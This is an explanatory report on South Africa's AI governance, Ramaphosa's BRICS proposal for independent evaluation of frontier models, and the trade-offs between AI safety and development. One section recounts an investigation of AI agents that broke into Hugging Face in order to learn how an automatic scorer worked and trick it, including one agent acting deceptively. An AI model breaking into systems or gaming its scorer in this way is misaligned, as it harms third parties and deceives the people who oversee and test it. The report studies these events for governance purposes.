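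The department also described four possible approaches: putting ethics first, regulating flexibly, concentrating on the economy, or following international standards. It acknowledged that strict ethical rules might slow innovation and that chasing growth might increase inequality. It recommended combining all four approaches rather than choosing between caution and growth.

The draft would not have bound any company even if Cabinet had adopted it unchanged. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) described it as a roadmap of principles that would inform later legislation. The draft has had no official force since its withdrawal.

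### The laws that already apply

South African law restricts some uses of AI, chiefly through the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA). It applies to organisations that handle personal information, whether or not they use AI. Section 71 restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated profiling of, for example, their health, creditworthiness or performance at work. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, the bank must give the applicant a chance to respond and enough information about the software's logic to do so. The Information Regulator, which enforces the Act, can order an organisation to stop using data unlawfully and can fine it up to 10 million rand.

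The word "solely" leaves a large gap in section 71. The section may not apply if an employee looks at the software's recommendations before approving them, even if the employee approves nearly all of them.

Other laws cover parts of the problem. The Cybercrimes Act of 2020 makes it a crime to break into a computer, but prosecutors have to prove that a person did so intentionally. This would be difficult in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack. Constitutional rights and administrative law can also limit what the state does with automated systems. The High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government's online-only grant applications and automated checks without an AI law.

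None of these laws requires a developer to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before South Africans can use it, and no public body has the job of testing it either. In the April draft, the department acknowledged that South Africa lacked institutions equipped to deal with the particular risks of AI. The country has capable researchers at its universities and at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state research organisation, who could form the core of a testing team. Unlike Kenya, South Africa was not a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes formed in 2024.

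### Was the New Delhi warning new?

South Africa was active in AI diplomacy long before September 2026. A senior official told ITWeb that the country led work on an AI blueprint for the African Union in 2021 and contributed to the union's Continental AI Strategy, which appeared in July 2024. The strategy emphasizes development most, but also covers building skills, attracting investment and reducing risks. It calls on member states to adopt national AI policies. Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia had done so by April 2026, according to DLA Piper.

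At the BRICS summit in Rio in July 2025, Ramaphosa spoke about AI mainly in terms of who would benefit. He said current choices would determine whether AI worsened global inequality, and agreed with Lula that it should not serve only "a few billionaires". He did not mention biological weapons, systems escaping human control or model testing.

South Africa also held the 2025 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. Ramaphosa told the Rio summit that it was a chance to address the limitations of international AI governance. The results mostly concerned access to AI. At the Johannesburg summit that November, which the United States boycotted, the leaders welcomed an "AI for Africa" initiative to improve the continent's computing power, skills and data, with the long-term aim of sovereign African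 AI capability.

Ramaphosa's request in New Delhi for investment therefore continued an existing policy. Human control was also already in both the 2025 BRICS statement and the April draft. His emphasis on severe dangers and his call for independent scientists to check developers' models were new.

The April draft suggests that some officials had started thinking about these dangers earlier, because it included the Safety Institute and the passage on highly capable models. But its reporting rules covered AI used by public bodies and did not require developers to disclose serious incidents. Ramaphosa therefore asked BRICS for more than his government had ever proposed at home, and he did so three months after it had formally retracted the draft.

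### Can a government that missed fake references call for evaluation?

South Africa's government is easy to criticise for wanting scientists to evaluate frontier models after it failed to notice half a dozen invented articles in its own draft. Checking whether an article exists usually takes a few minutes, while testing a model properly may take a team of specialists weeks. Several people had a chance to catch the mistake. Officials wrote the draft, the department's acting head signed the foreword, Malatsi signed the notice and Cabinet approved the text. According to Schutters, Malatsi said he had given the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft. *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) takes its headline from his explanation that nobody had examined the sources.

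This is good evidence that the department is not ready to evaluate AI itself. It is a much weaker argument against Ramaphosa's proposal, because he wanted independent scientists to do the work rather than South African civil servants. His ministers' failure to read carefully has no bearing on whether AI companies should be the only judges of their own models. The embarrassment could still reduce South Africa's influence, since other governments may doubt that it could help run a new scientific body.

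The best reply is that the affair shows the value of outside checks. Malatsi told Parliament that the department had not noticed the problem until the news reports, according to TechCabal's *South Africa delays AI policy to 2027 after citation scandal forces rethink* (2026). Officials may trust a document because their colleagues wrote it, or hesitate to delay something their minister wants to publish. Journalists have neither reason, and News24 exposed the problem within 15 days. The country's academy of science, ASSAf (2026), treated the withdrawal as an opportunity for more scientific rigour, transparency and expert oversight.

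Malatsi drew a slightly different lesson, that people must supervise AI vigilantly. But people had supervised this draft, at least formally, and each may have assumed that someone else had checked the sources. Ramaphosa's principle of meaningful human control could fail in the same way.

News24 could check the policy's references only because the government had published them, whereas OpenAI's outside investigators had to rely on the company for access. The department reacted quickly in April, and it has since suspended two officials and introduced internal rules on using AI. But it is now rewriting the policy in private, and its officials would not brief Parliament. The expert panel should catch some errors, although the minister set it up. Everyone else will have to wait to see the new text until Cabinet has approved it a second time.

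## Could a BRICS body evaluate AI independently?

A BRICS laboratory could test any model that people can download, including the best Chinese ones, without permission. It could not get internal access at OpenAI or Anthropic unless the companies granted it, and even invited evaluators see only part of what they need.

### What a thorough evaluation takes

To test a new frontier model before its release, evaluators first need a version close to the final one, preferably with its safeguards turned down. They give it tools and set it tasks, such as breaking into a dummy network, and run each task many times because the model may fail once and succeed the next time. Then they turn the safeguards back on and try to get round them. If they have only a few days, they might show that the model is dangerous, but they could hardly show that it is safe. A poor score can also mean that the testers didn't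 find the right way to use the model.

Rare behaviour is especially expensive to find. If a model does something dangerous with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In Anthropic's tests, AI broke into a real organisation in about 1 in 47,000 runs. A laboratory that did 1,000 similar runs would have about a 2% chance of seeing a break-in. It would need about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance, so computing power limits what evaluators can find.

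The runs show what a model does but often not why. To find out, evaluators need the developer's records of how it trained the model and what went wrong. They also need people who can interpret those records, and the freedom to publish results the developer dislikes.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much access an outside team can get, although it examined a past incident rather than a model before release. Wijk and colleagues had arranged to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

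This access changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke in to steal answers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task within about four hours. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject a right answer obtained any other way. Wijk and colleagues found that most joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. A company that believed the first account might just guard its answers better, while the second also gives it a reason to stop setting impossible tasks.

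OpenAI had blocked access to the model behind about 95% of the activity, even for its own researchers, so the team could not rerun it to see what it would do in slightly different circumstances. The team and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

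There was far too much material for three people to read. A million tokens would take a person about 50 hours at normal speed, and many transcripts ran to several million. The team left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 in free credits. Sol had also produced roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. The AI analysts made mistakes, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. A BRICS laboratory could avoid the conflict of interest by using another company's model, but it would still have to check the results.

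METR took no payment from OpenAI, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some drafting and editing decisions. A reader on the forum LessWrong argued that nobody should call such a report independent. The reader wanted AI investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes. Its investigators can demand records by law and do not depend on being invited back. The reader's criticism of the terms is fair, but the findings are still valuable, and one of them corrected OpenAI's own account.

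### Which models could BRICS reach?

A BRICS body would have less access to American models than METR had, but in some ways it could examine Chinese open-weight models more freely.

| What evaluators need | METR at OpenAI | BRICS testing a closed American model | BRICS testing a Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No access to the main one | Public version, after release | Full copy, after release |
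| Training and incident records | Transcripts from one incident | Whatever the company publishes | Whatever the company publishes, unless Beijing requires more |
| Skilled testers | Three visitors, with help from OpenAI staff | Specialists from member countries | Specialists from member countries |
| Computing power | $400,000 in free credits | Payment for each use | Its own or rented chips |
| Freedom to publish | OpenAI could remove confidential material | Depends on the members | Depends on the members, including China |

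BRICS testers could pay for ordinary access to a closed American model and test the public version, but dangerous requests would often trigger its safeguards. Even the METR team's analysis triggered OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse until the company switched them off. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Russia or Iran, so testers in countries such as South Africa, India or Brazil would have to do the work.

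A government can set conditions for foreign developers that want to sell in its market. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate those models and report serious incidents, wherever the companies are based. But the EU has common laws, courts and an office to enforce them. For BRICS to do the same, each member would have to pass its own law, and South Africa does not yet even have an AI policy.

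Open-weight models are much easier to test. One of the largest, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). If a laboratory compressed each parameter to half a byte, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes. A machine with eight 141-gigabyte GPUs holds only 1.1 terabytes, so the laboratory would need two machines to run the model. At the price Cassava seems to be paying, they would cost just under $1 million. Testing for very rare behaviour would take more machines or a long time.

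With a full copy of the model, the testers could also remove its safeguards and measure what a determined criminal could do with it. Their warning would come too late to recall the model, but it could still help hospitals and banks prepare, and help government departments avoid the model.

China could offer earlier access by asking its companies to let BRICS testers see models before release. It already requires companies to submit many public AI services for a security assessment, and no other member has so many companies near the frontier. Xi's open-source community would give members models to use, but it wouldn't give evaluators a chance to object before those models are released.

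### Eleven governments and no inspectors

BRICS has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or inspectors. A different member chairs it each year and organises most of the work. Jiang (2026) writes in *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* that the group works through leaders' summits and ministerial meetings but still lacks joint platforms for influencing international AI rules. Its record-keeping is also weak. In September 2025 its foreign ministers said they needed a common database for BRICS documents, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025).

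BRICS decisions require consensus, which can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. When the foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May 2026, they failed to agree on a joint statement because of divisions over the Iran war, Al Jazeera reported. India instead issued a chair's statement, *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026), which records "differing views among some members" on the Middle East. It can be mistaken for a joint statement because it describes what "the Ministers" agreed, welcomed and noted. The leaders did agree on a joint declaration four months later, but an evaluation body that needed unanimous approval for its budget every year could lose its funding in a dispute over a war.

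BRICS has built a lasting institution before. Its leaders considered the idea of a development bank in New Delhi in 2012, signed a treaty in 2014 and opened the New Development Bank in Shanghai in 2015. But the group had only five members then, and all of them wanted a bank that could lend to them. An evaluation body would sometimes publish reports that a member would prefer to keep private.

This problem is most serious with China. If publication required consensus, Beijing could block a report that found a Chinese model gave useful help to hackers. The body would then be independent of American developers but not of China, whose models it could test most easily. Its founders could reduce the risk by appointing scientists for fixed terms, funding them for several years at a time and letting them publish without government approval. China would have to accept those rules before anyone knew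 which models would do badly.

### What BRICS could do without developers' consent

Some of the work would not need a new institution. Universities in different countries could agree on a set of tests, download the same model and each test it in the languages they know. South Africans could cover isiZulu and Sesotho, Ethiopians Amharic, and Indians Hindi or Tamil. This would address gaps left by English-only safety tests, and each university could publish its results even if the governments disagreed. No university has enough speakers of all these languages, so BRICS could help by funding the joint work.

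Members could also pool AI incident reports from victims as well as developers. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. A hospital in Durban or a bank in São Paulo could send BRICS a similar report without the developer's help. If several countries noticed similar attacks in the same week, they might recognise a common cause that none could see alone.

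Such a register would miss incidents that never left a company's own computers, and those may be numerous. METR had already documented dozens of other cases across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Governments might also hesitate to share what they know. A report on how someone broke into an Indian power company would help the next attacker, and India might not want China to read it. Members could exchange short summaries first and keep the technical details to themselves.

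Public purchasing gives governments some influence over closed models too. Before buying an AI system for clinics, a health department could require safety results in local languages, prompt notice of serious incidents and permission for outside researchers to test it. South Africa's clinics might spend only about $4 million a year on such a system, which is too little to change an American company's plans. A company would find it harder to ignore several large countries asking for the same conditions, though it could still decline. A department that downloads a free model has no supplier to bargain with.

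None of this would let BRICS examine an unreleased American model, read OpenAI's training records, or force a company to report an incident or delay a release. To get warning of an incident like the July break-in, BRICS would need the companies' agreement or help from the American government.

### The bodies that already exist

Four international efforts overlap with Ramaphosa's proposal, but only the network of national AI institutes focuses on testing models.

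| Body | Main job | Members | Power over developers | African participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | None | Includes experts from South Africa, Nigeria, Senegal and Uganda |
| International AI Safety Report | Review of research on the abilities and risks of advanced AI | More than 100 experts | None | Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda nominated advisers for the 2025 edition |
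| Network of national AI institutes | Shared testing methods and joint tests | Ten founders, including Britain, the United States, Singapore and the EU | None as a network; institutes rely on national law or companies' consent | Kenya was a founder |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Training, technology sharing and support for the UN | 37 states | None in its stated priorities | 13 states, including South Africa |

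The **UN panel** is the most widely representative scientific body of the four. The General Assembly appointed its experts until February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. According to AI4D, a research network to which both belong, they include Vukosi Marivate, a South African specialist in African languages, and Joyce Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and presented it a few days later at a dialogue with governments in Geneva. The UN plans another session of the dialogue in New York in 2027. Test results from a BRICS laboratory would give the panel evidence that it does not produce itself.

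**The International AI Safety Report** does a similar job but focuses on advanced AI and its dangers. South Africa did not nominate an adviser for the 2025 edition, though Brazil, China and India were among the 30 countries that did.

**The network of national institutes** comes closest to what Ramaphosa described. Britain's institute, for example, tests some frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. None of the network's ten founders belongs to BRICS. If South Africa set up the safety institute proposed in its withdrawn draft policy and joined the network, the institute's staff could learn from experienced testers much sooner than BRICS could train its own. The drawback for Ramaphosa is that South Africa would be a late and junior member of a network founded mostly by rich countries.

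**WAICO** is China's project. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Eight more countries had joined by early August. South Africa was a founding member, and its science minister, Blade Nzimande, promised to help get the organisation running, according to SAnews' *South Africa, China deepen AI and science partnership at global summit* (2026). The other African members are Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Zambia.

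South Africa had therefore joined one new AI organisation two months before it proposed another. WAICO's agreement allows its council to create working groups, so members could ask for one on model testing. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that the organisation was still settling its leadership, and asks whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, has reason to watch for this, but the concern is reasonable when most members have little AI expertise of their own.

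SESEC's list of WAICO members included seven of the eleven BRICS countries, but not India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. A BRICS body would bring in India, which has the engineers to check Chinese models and good reason not to simply accept China's claims about them. That is an advantage over WAICO, but including India would also make agreement harder.

### Since September

By early December 2026 there was no sign that BRICS had set up Ramaphosa's mechanism, given it a budget or asked officials to design it. On the day he proposed the mechanism, Ramaphosa told reporters at the end of the summit that what had stood out was the group's commitment to a multilateral system without a dominant country, SAnews reported.

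The best opportunity to revive it was the meeting of BRICS parliaments in New Delhi on 27 October. In their joint statement, the parliamentarians called for the "safe, secure inclusive and reliable" development of AI and for reducing potential risks, according to IANS. They were more specific about protecting personal data and building their own technology, and IANS reported no mention of independent evaluation. Parliaments could not have created the body, but their support would have given South Africa something to cite in the next round of negotiations.

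China will chair BRICS during that round and host the 2027 summit, so it will have a great deal of influence over what officials discuss. It might welcome an evaluation body as proof that it takes safety seriously, especially if the first tests were of American models. Or it could argue that WAICO, based in Shanghai, already gives developing countries a place to cooperate on AI. South Africa could make its case more easily if it had results to show. A few universities in willing member countries could test one open-weight model in several languages and publish their findings before the leaders meet.

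## Does caution about AI slow development?

Some kinds of caution about AI would slow a poorer country's development, while others would hardly affect it. The word covers at least three policies. Companies can build stronger models more slowly, as Amodei asked them to in September. A hospital or government department can test an AI tool before its staff rely on it. Developers and governments can restrict access to models or the chips to run them.

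### What each policy costs

| Policy | Who decides | What a poorer country loses |
|---|---|---|
| Building stronger models more slowly | A few companies and their governments, mostly American and Chinese | Better and cheaper models come later |
| Testing a tool before using it | The buyer | A few months of the tool's benefits, and the price of the test |
| Restricting who may have a model or chips | Foreign developers and governments | Possibly all access, for as long as the restriction lasts |

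A slowdown might harm poorer countries less than they fear, because much of their gain from AI so far did not depend on the newest models. The World Bank finds that the gains already visible in public services come largely from predictive AI, which estimates something specific, such as when the rains will start. A pause at OpenAI would not have delayed India's monsoon forecasts. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reports analysts' view that India, which is not at the frontier, has more immediate reason to think about spreading AI and managing the consequences.

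A long slowdown could still do serious harm. Newer models are better at African languages and often cheaper for the same work. A slowdown would delay further improvements like these, as well as any medical discoveries that stronger AI made possible. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, most of them in poorer countries, so delaying a better vaccine by even a year could lead to many deaths.

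A buyer can stop testing once it has learned enough, but people affected by restrictions usually have no say in when the restrictions end.

A slowdown could also restrict South Africa's access to chips. Amodei's plan includes strict limits on chip exports to companies and countries that don't agree to prioritise safety, according to *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article EconoTimes republished from The Conversation. South Africa has no AI policy and no public body that tests models, so it might struggle to show that it prioritises safety.

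### The argument that caution hurts the poor

African governments mostly present AI as an opportunity. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and statements and the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union. They rated emphasis on development high in every strategy, but attention to safety low in six countries' strategies. South Africa's strategy was one of only two that they called cautious in tone. They also quote Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressing impatience: "Our slumber worries me more than AI". The ratings are two readers' judgements of what governments wrote, so they don't show whether cautious countries develop more slowly.

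The World Bank shares some of this urgency. Mr Nayyar, a bank official, told The National (2026) that countries should act now to lay the foundations for AI. But these are things like electricity, internet access and schools, which countries can build without waiting for safety tests. On regulation, the bank wants governments to start with voluntary industry standards and existing laws, and to avoid rules that create unnecessary barriers. That is much milder than the compulsory reporting and outside authority that Ramaphosa wants.

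Jiang Qingquan of Xiamen University of Technology went further in China Daily, arguing that the world should work out how all countries can use AI "before discussing its regulation". This order is hard to follow in practice, because a health department has to decide whether a chatbot may see patients' records before any nurse uses it. China itself already requires security assessments for many public AI services.

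The complaint that rules favour large companies has more merit. A safety standard that costs $1 million to meet would take half the revenue of a Cape Town start-up earning $2 million, but only 0.002% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion. EconoTimes raises the possibility that costly standards and chip limits would block smaller rivals, especially Chinese ones. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) adds that rules made elsewhere put pressure on developing countries to adapt their own institutions.

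Governments can avoid much of this by applying the expensive rules only to frontier models, which no South African company builds. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that thresholds based on computing power can keep local developers out and make them dependent on services from rich countries. That is a good argument against limits on chips but a weaker one against requiring tests of the largest models, because a university adapting a small model would fall far below any sensible threshold. The paper also warns about imported AI systems that help police or governments abuse people without answering to anyone locally, which is a reason to test such systems more.

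The remaining fear is that a pause would preserve the leaders' advantage. MK wanted a pause but thought it would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy" without wider access. According to EconoTimes, President Donald Trump had nearly the opposite concern and rejected a slowdown because he thought the United States would lose ground to China.

Whether a pause in AI development would let the followers catch up depends on who has to pause. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If only American companies paused for six months, Chinese companies might catch up. If everyone paused, or if chip limits held the followers back, the leaders would stay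 ahead.

A pause that binds everyone may be impossible to arrange. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that neither Washington nor Beijing would trust the other to stop unless it could check. But the current hierarchy among countries can also become entrenched without a pause. According to the United Nations University's *Algorithm divide*, AI is already concentrating economic advantage in the countries that dominate today. South Africa has no frontier AI company that could catch up, with or without a pause. It is behind in using AI, and it could keep training nurses and digitising clinic records during a pause.

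### The argument that caution helps

Iluobe and Selvan consider the idea that AI safety is a luxury good, something governments pay for only after meeting basic needs. They think this explains only part of the pattern. Disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses have already reached Africa, so governments can't treat them as problems for a richer future. Iluobe and Selvan also argue that the trade-off between safety and opportunity "is not fixed", because it depends on politics and institutions, including large technology companies' influence on which issues governments treat as urgent.

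Making AI easier to trust can weaken the trade-off. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* describes officials in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) who receive many offers from AI suppliers while senior leaders press them to keep up. An official who can't tell a good product from a bad one may buy nothing, or may buy whatever has the best marketing. Standards would give officials more confidence. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and the readiness of institutions.

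The claim that trust speeds adoption is plausible but hard to test. Well-run countries probably check AI tools more carefully and also adopt them faster, so a simple comparison between countries would overstate the effect of the checks. Checks also reduce trust when a product fails them, and slower adoption is then the right result.

A second argument is that mistakes do more harm where public services are weak. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) says that some AI risks disproportionately affect less developed countries. If an AI adviser wrongly sends a patient home from a private hospital in Johannesburg, the patient can see another doctor that afternoon, but in a remote village the next chance may be a week away. A forum post, *AI enabled coups will happen first in developing countries*, applies similar reasoning to politics. It predicts that small groups will first use AI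 to seize lasting power in countries that use frontier models without building them, because the safeguards in countries that build the models don't protect people elsewhere. This is speculation, but many countries do have weak courts and legislatures.

However, weak services also increase the benefits of AI. The same villager has the most to gain from good advice because no doctor is available to give it. Poverty therefore makes both mistakes and delays more harmful, so poverty alone doesn't determine whether a government should wait.

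Evaluation also helps buyers bargain. Governments in low- and middle-income countries spend about $5.4 trillion a year on goods and services, according to the Center for Global Development, although AI is still a small part of this. The World Bank wants them to use their buying power to test AI products. A health department could, for example, collect 500 patient notes in isiZulu with diagnoses that doctors had agreed on, run any supplier's model on them, and switch when a cheaper one did as well. It would have to keep the notes secret, or suppliers could train their models on the answers. The Center for Global Development asks whether contracts based on such tests would reduce dependence on one supplier, or whether the tests would go out of date too quickly.

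### An illustration: should a clinic network wait?

Imagine a network of public clinics with 100,000 patient visits a month. It can introduce an AI adviser now or delay it by *t* months to test it. Waiting pays when:

*p* × *H* > *b* × *t*

Here *p* is the chance that testing finds and fixes a serious fault, *H* is the harm this avoids, and *b* is the benefit the network gives up for each month it waits.

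The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the adviser would normally prevent four treatment failures per 1,000 visits, so *b* is 400 a month. There is a 40% chance that the adviser has a serious fault, such as misreading descriptions of chest pain in isiZulu. The testers would find and fix such a fault three times out of four, so *p* is 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.3. If nobody found the fault before launch, it would cause 300 treatment failures a month for a year, so *H* is 3,600.

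On average, testing prevents 0.3 × 3,600 = 1,080 failures. Each month of delay offsets 400 of these, so the network should wait at most 1,080 ÷ 400 = 2.7 months. This limit depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | *p* | *H* | *b* | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.3 | 3,600 | 400 | 2.7 months |
| The adviser prevents only one failure per 1,000 visits | 0.3 | 3,600 | 100 | 10.8 months |
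| Staff would notice the fault two months after launch | 0.3 | 600 | 400 | About two weeks |
| The testers find few faults | 0.1 | 3,600 | 400 | 0.9 months |

Delay is easier to justify when nobody knows whether a tool works. The trial in Nairobi's clinics could not rule out that AI Consult had no benefit for patients, and if it had none, they would have lost nothing by waiting for it. A longer delay would also be justified if a fault in the tool killed patients, because the clinic network should give each death far more weight than a cough that came back.

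Good monitoring after launch can replace some of the testing beforehand. Clinics with paper records are less able to notice a pattern of mistakes, so they have more reason to test first. The network could also start with ten clinics while the tests continue. Patients there would get the benefits early, and a fault would harm fewer people.

Independent evaluation can also shorten the delay. If scientists elsewhere had already tested the adviser and published the results, the South African clinics might only need to check how it handles local languages and diseases. A poor test that took a year and found nothing would lengthen the delay.

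### Why the same sum does not work for frontier models

The clinic network can switch off a bad adviser, so the harm is limited. If a frontier model helped someone release a deadly virus, or permanently escaped human control, nobody could undo the damage. We also have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate *p*, and small changes to a guess matter a great deal when *H* could be millions of deaths.

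The benefits of moving faster are just as uncertain. The clinics would be delaying an existing tool, whereas slowing frontier AI development delays models whose uses nobody knows yet. The clinics also control whether the delay happens, while one AI company's pause may achieve little if its rivals continue. Finally, a company in California decides on behalf of people in Durban who have no say in the decision.

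Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to do the calculation anyway. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today can expect about 40 more years on average without it, and 1,400 years if it arrives safely and brings much better medicine. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises average life expectancy when:

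(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97%. In more realistic versions, safety improves while people wait, and the best delay is usually a few years at most. Giving extra weight to the worst-off people shortens the delay further. This is the most extreme form of the argument that delay hurts the poor.

The result depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the same formula would justify a risk of no more than 33%. Bostrom counts only people already alive, not those who would never be born because of a catastrophe. The simplest model also assumes that everyone gains equally, but Covid-19 vaccines reached Africans much later than people in rich countries. If the new medicine also reached them later, Africans would face the full risk immediately but wait longer for the benefit. In *Full speed ahead*,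 Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom argues that, under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. But the July break-in happened during testing, so a pause before deployment would have come too late to prevent it.

### Open weights cannot be recalled

Open-weight models are the hardest case. Nobody can withdraw a model once someone has downloaded it, so South Africa can rely on one without a foreign company cutting off access, but criminals can also keep using a dangerous one.

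*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists benefits of open-weight models beyond price, namely outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and the spread of power over AI beyond a few countries and laboratories. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026), Munga writes that African developers choose between models on practical grounds, such as cost, availability and how much control they keep. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) compares using closed models to renting and using open ones to owning. Its author works for Reflection, an AI company, and so may have an interest in promoting open models.

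A country that owns a model still depends on others if it lacks the computers to run it. Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is repeating the strategy of the telecoms company Huawei by giving away open-weight models and selling the products around them. Still, a country that runs such a model on rented Chinese servers can move it to another provider, which it could not do with a closed model.

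The danger is growing because open models are now nearly as capable as the best closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports a test that OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. A high score doesn't prove that a model could guide an amateur through an attack. But if gpt-oss-120b could, the safeguards on the closed model wouldn't stop an attacker, who could download the open one and remove its safeguards.

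Developers often reply that one more release adds little risk when similar models are already public. Even if that is true of each release, it is a bad guide to policy. If every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the same reasoning would justify releasing all of them, including the one that makes an attack possible.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle way, in which developers would release models in tiers according to specific safety tests and withhold any model they could not release safely. The tests have to come before publication because, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

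At first, South Africa would lose very little if the most dangerous models were withheld, because its clinics and schools could keep using the last model that passed. The loss would grow over time. If every later model was too dangerous to publish, open models would stop improving while closed ones kept getting better, and South Africa would again have to rent the best AI from abroad.

Better safeguards could postpone that choice. For example, a developer might remove dangerous biology from the training data, so that the model never learns it and users have a harder time adding it later. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that private companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models. Public funding for such research would serve both halves of Ramaphosa's proposal.

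### How far investment resolves the conflict

Pairing safeguards with investment removes most of the conflict over testing. A team adapting a model to isiZulu needs a good isiZulu test to tell whether it succeeded, and a health department can use the same test to choose a supplier. The pairing is less relevant to a slowdown, which Ramaphosa did not request.

The conflict over restrictions remains. Ramaphosa wants safeguards to strengthen as AI becomes more capable, and at some level of capability that has to mean not publishing a model's weights. Investment can't make up for this, because South Africa could spend $180 million on a national computing facility and still have only older models to run on it.

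The investment is also less certain than the safeguards. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that the world has no systematic way to provide AI development aid. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) warns that high public debt leaves many governments little room for expensive AI projects. If governments agreed on the safeguards but did not fund the investment, poorer countries would have to accept the restrictions without the capacity that was supposed to make them fair.

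South Africa could ask for a stricter bargain, in which BRICS members support limits on publishing the most dangerous models only if developers guarantee them another form of access. A secure data centre in Johannesburg might run a withheld model for hospitals and universities across the region, while local scientists check how people use it. That would give these institutions better AI than an old open model, but the developer could still refuse to supply the next version.
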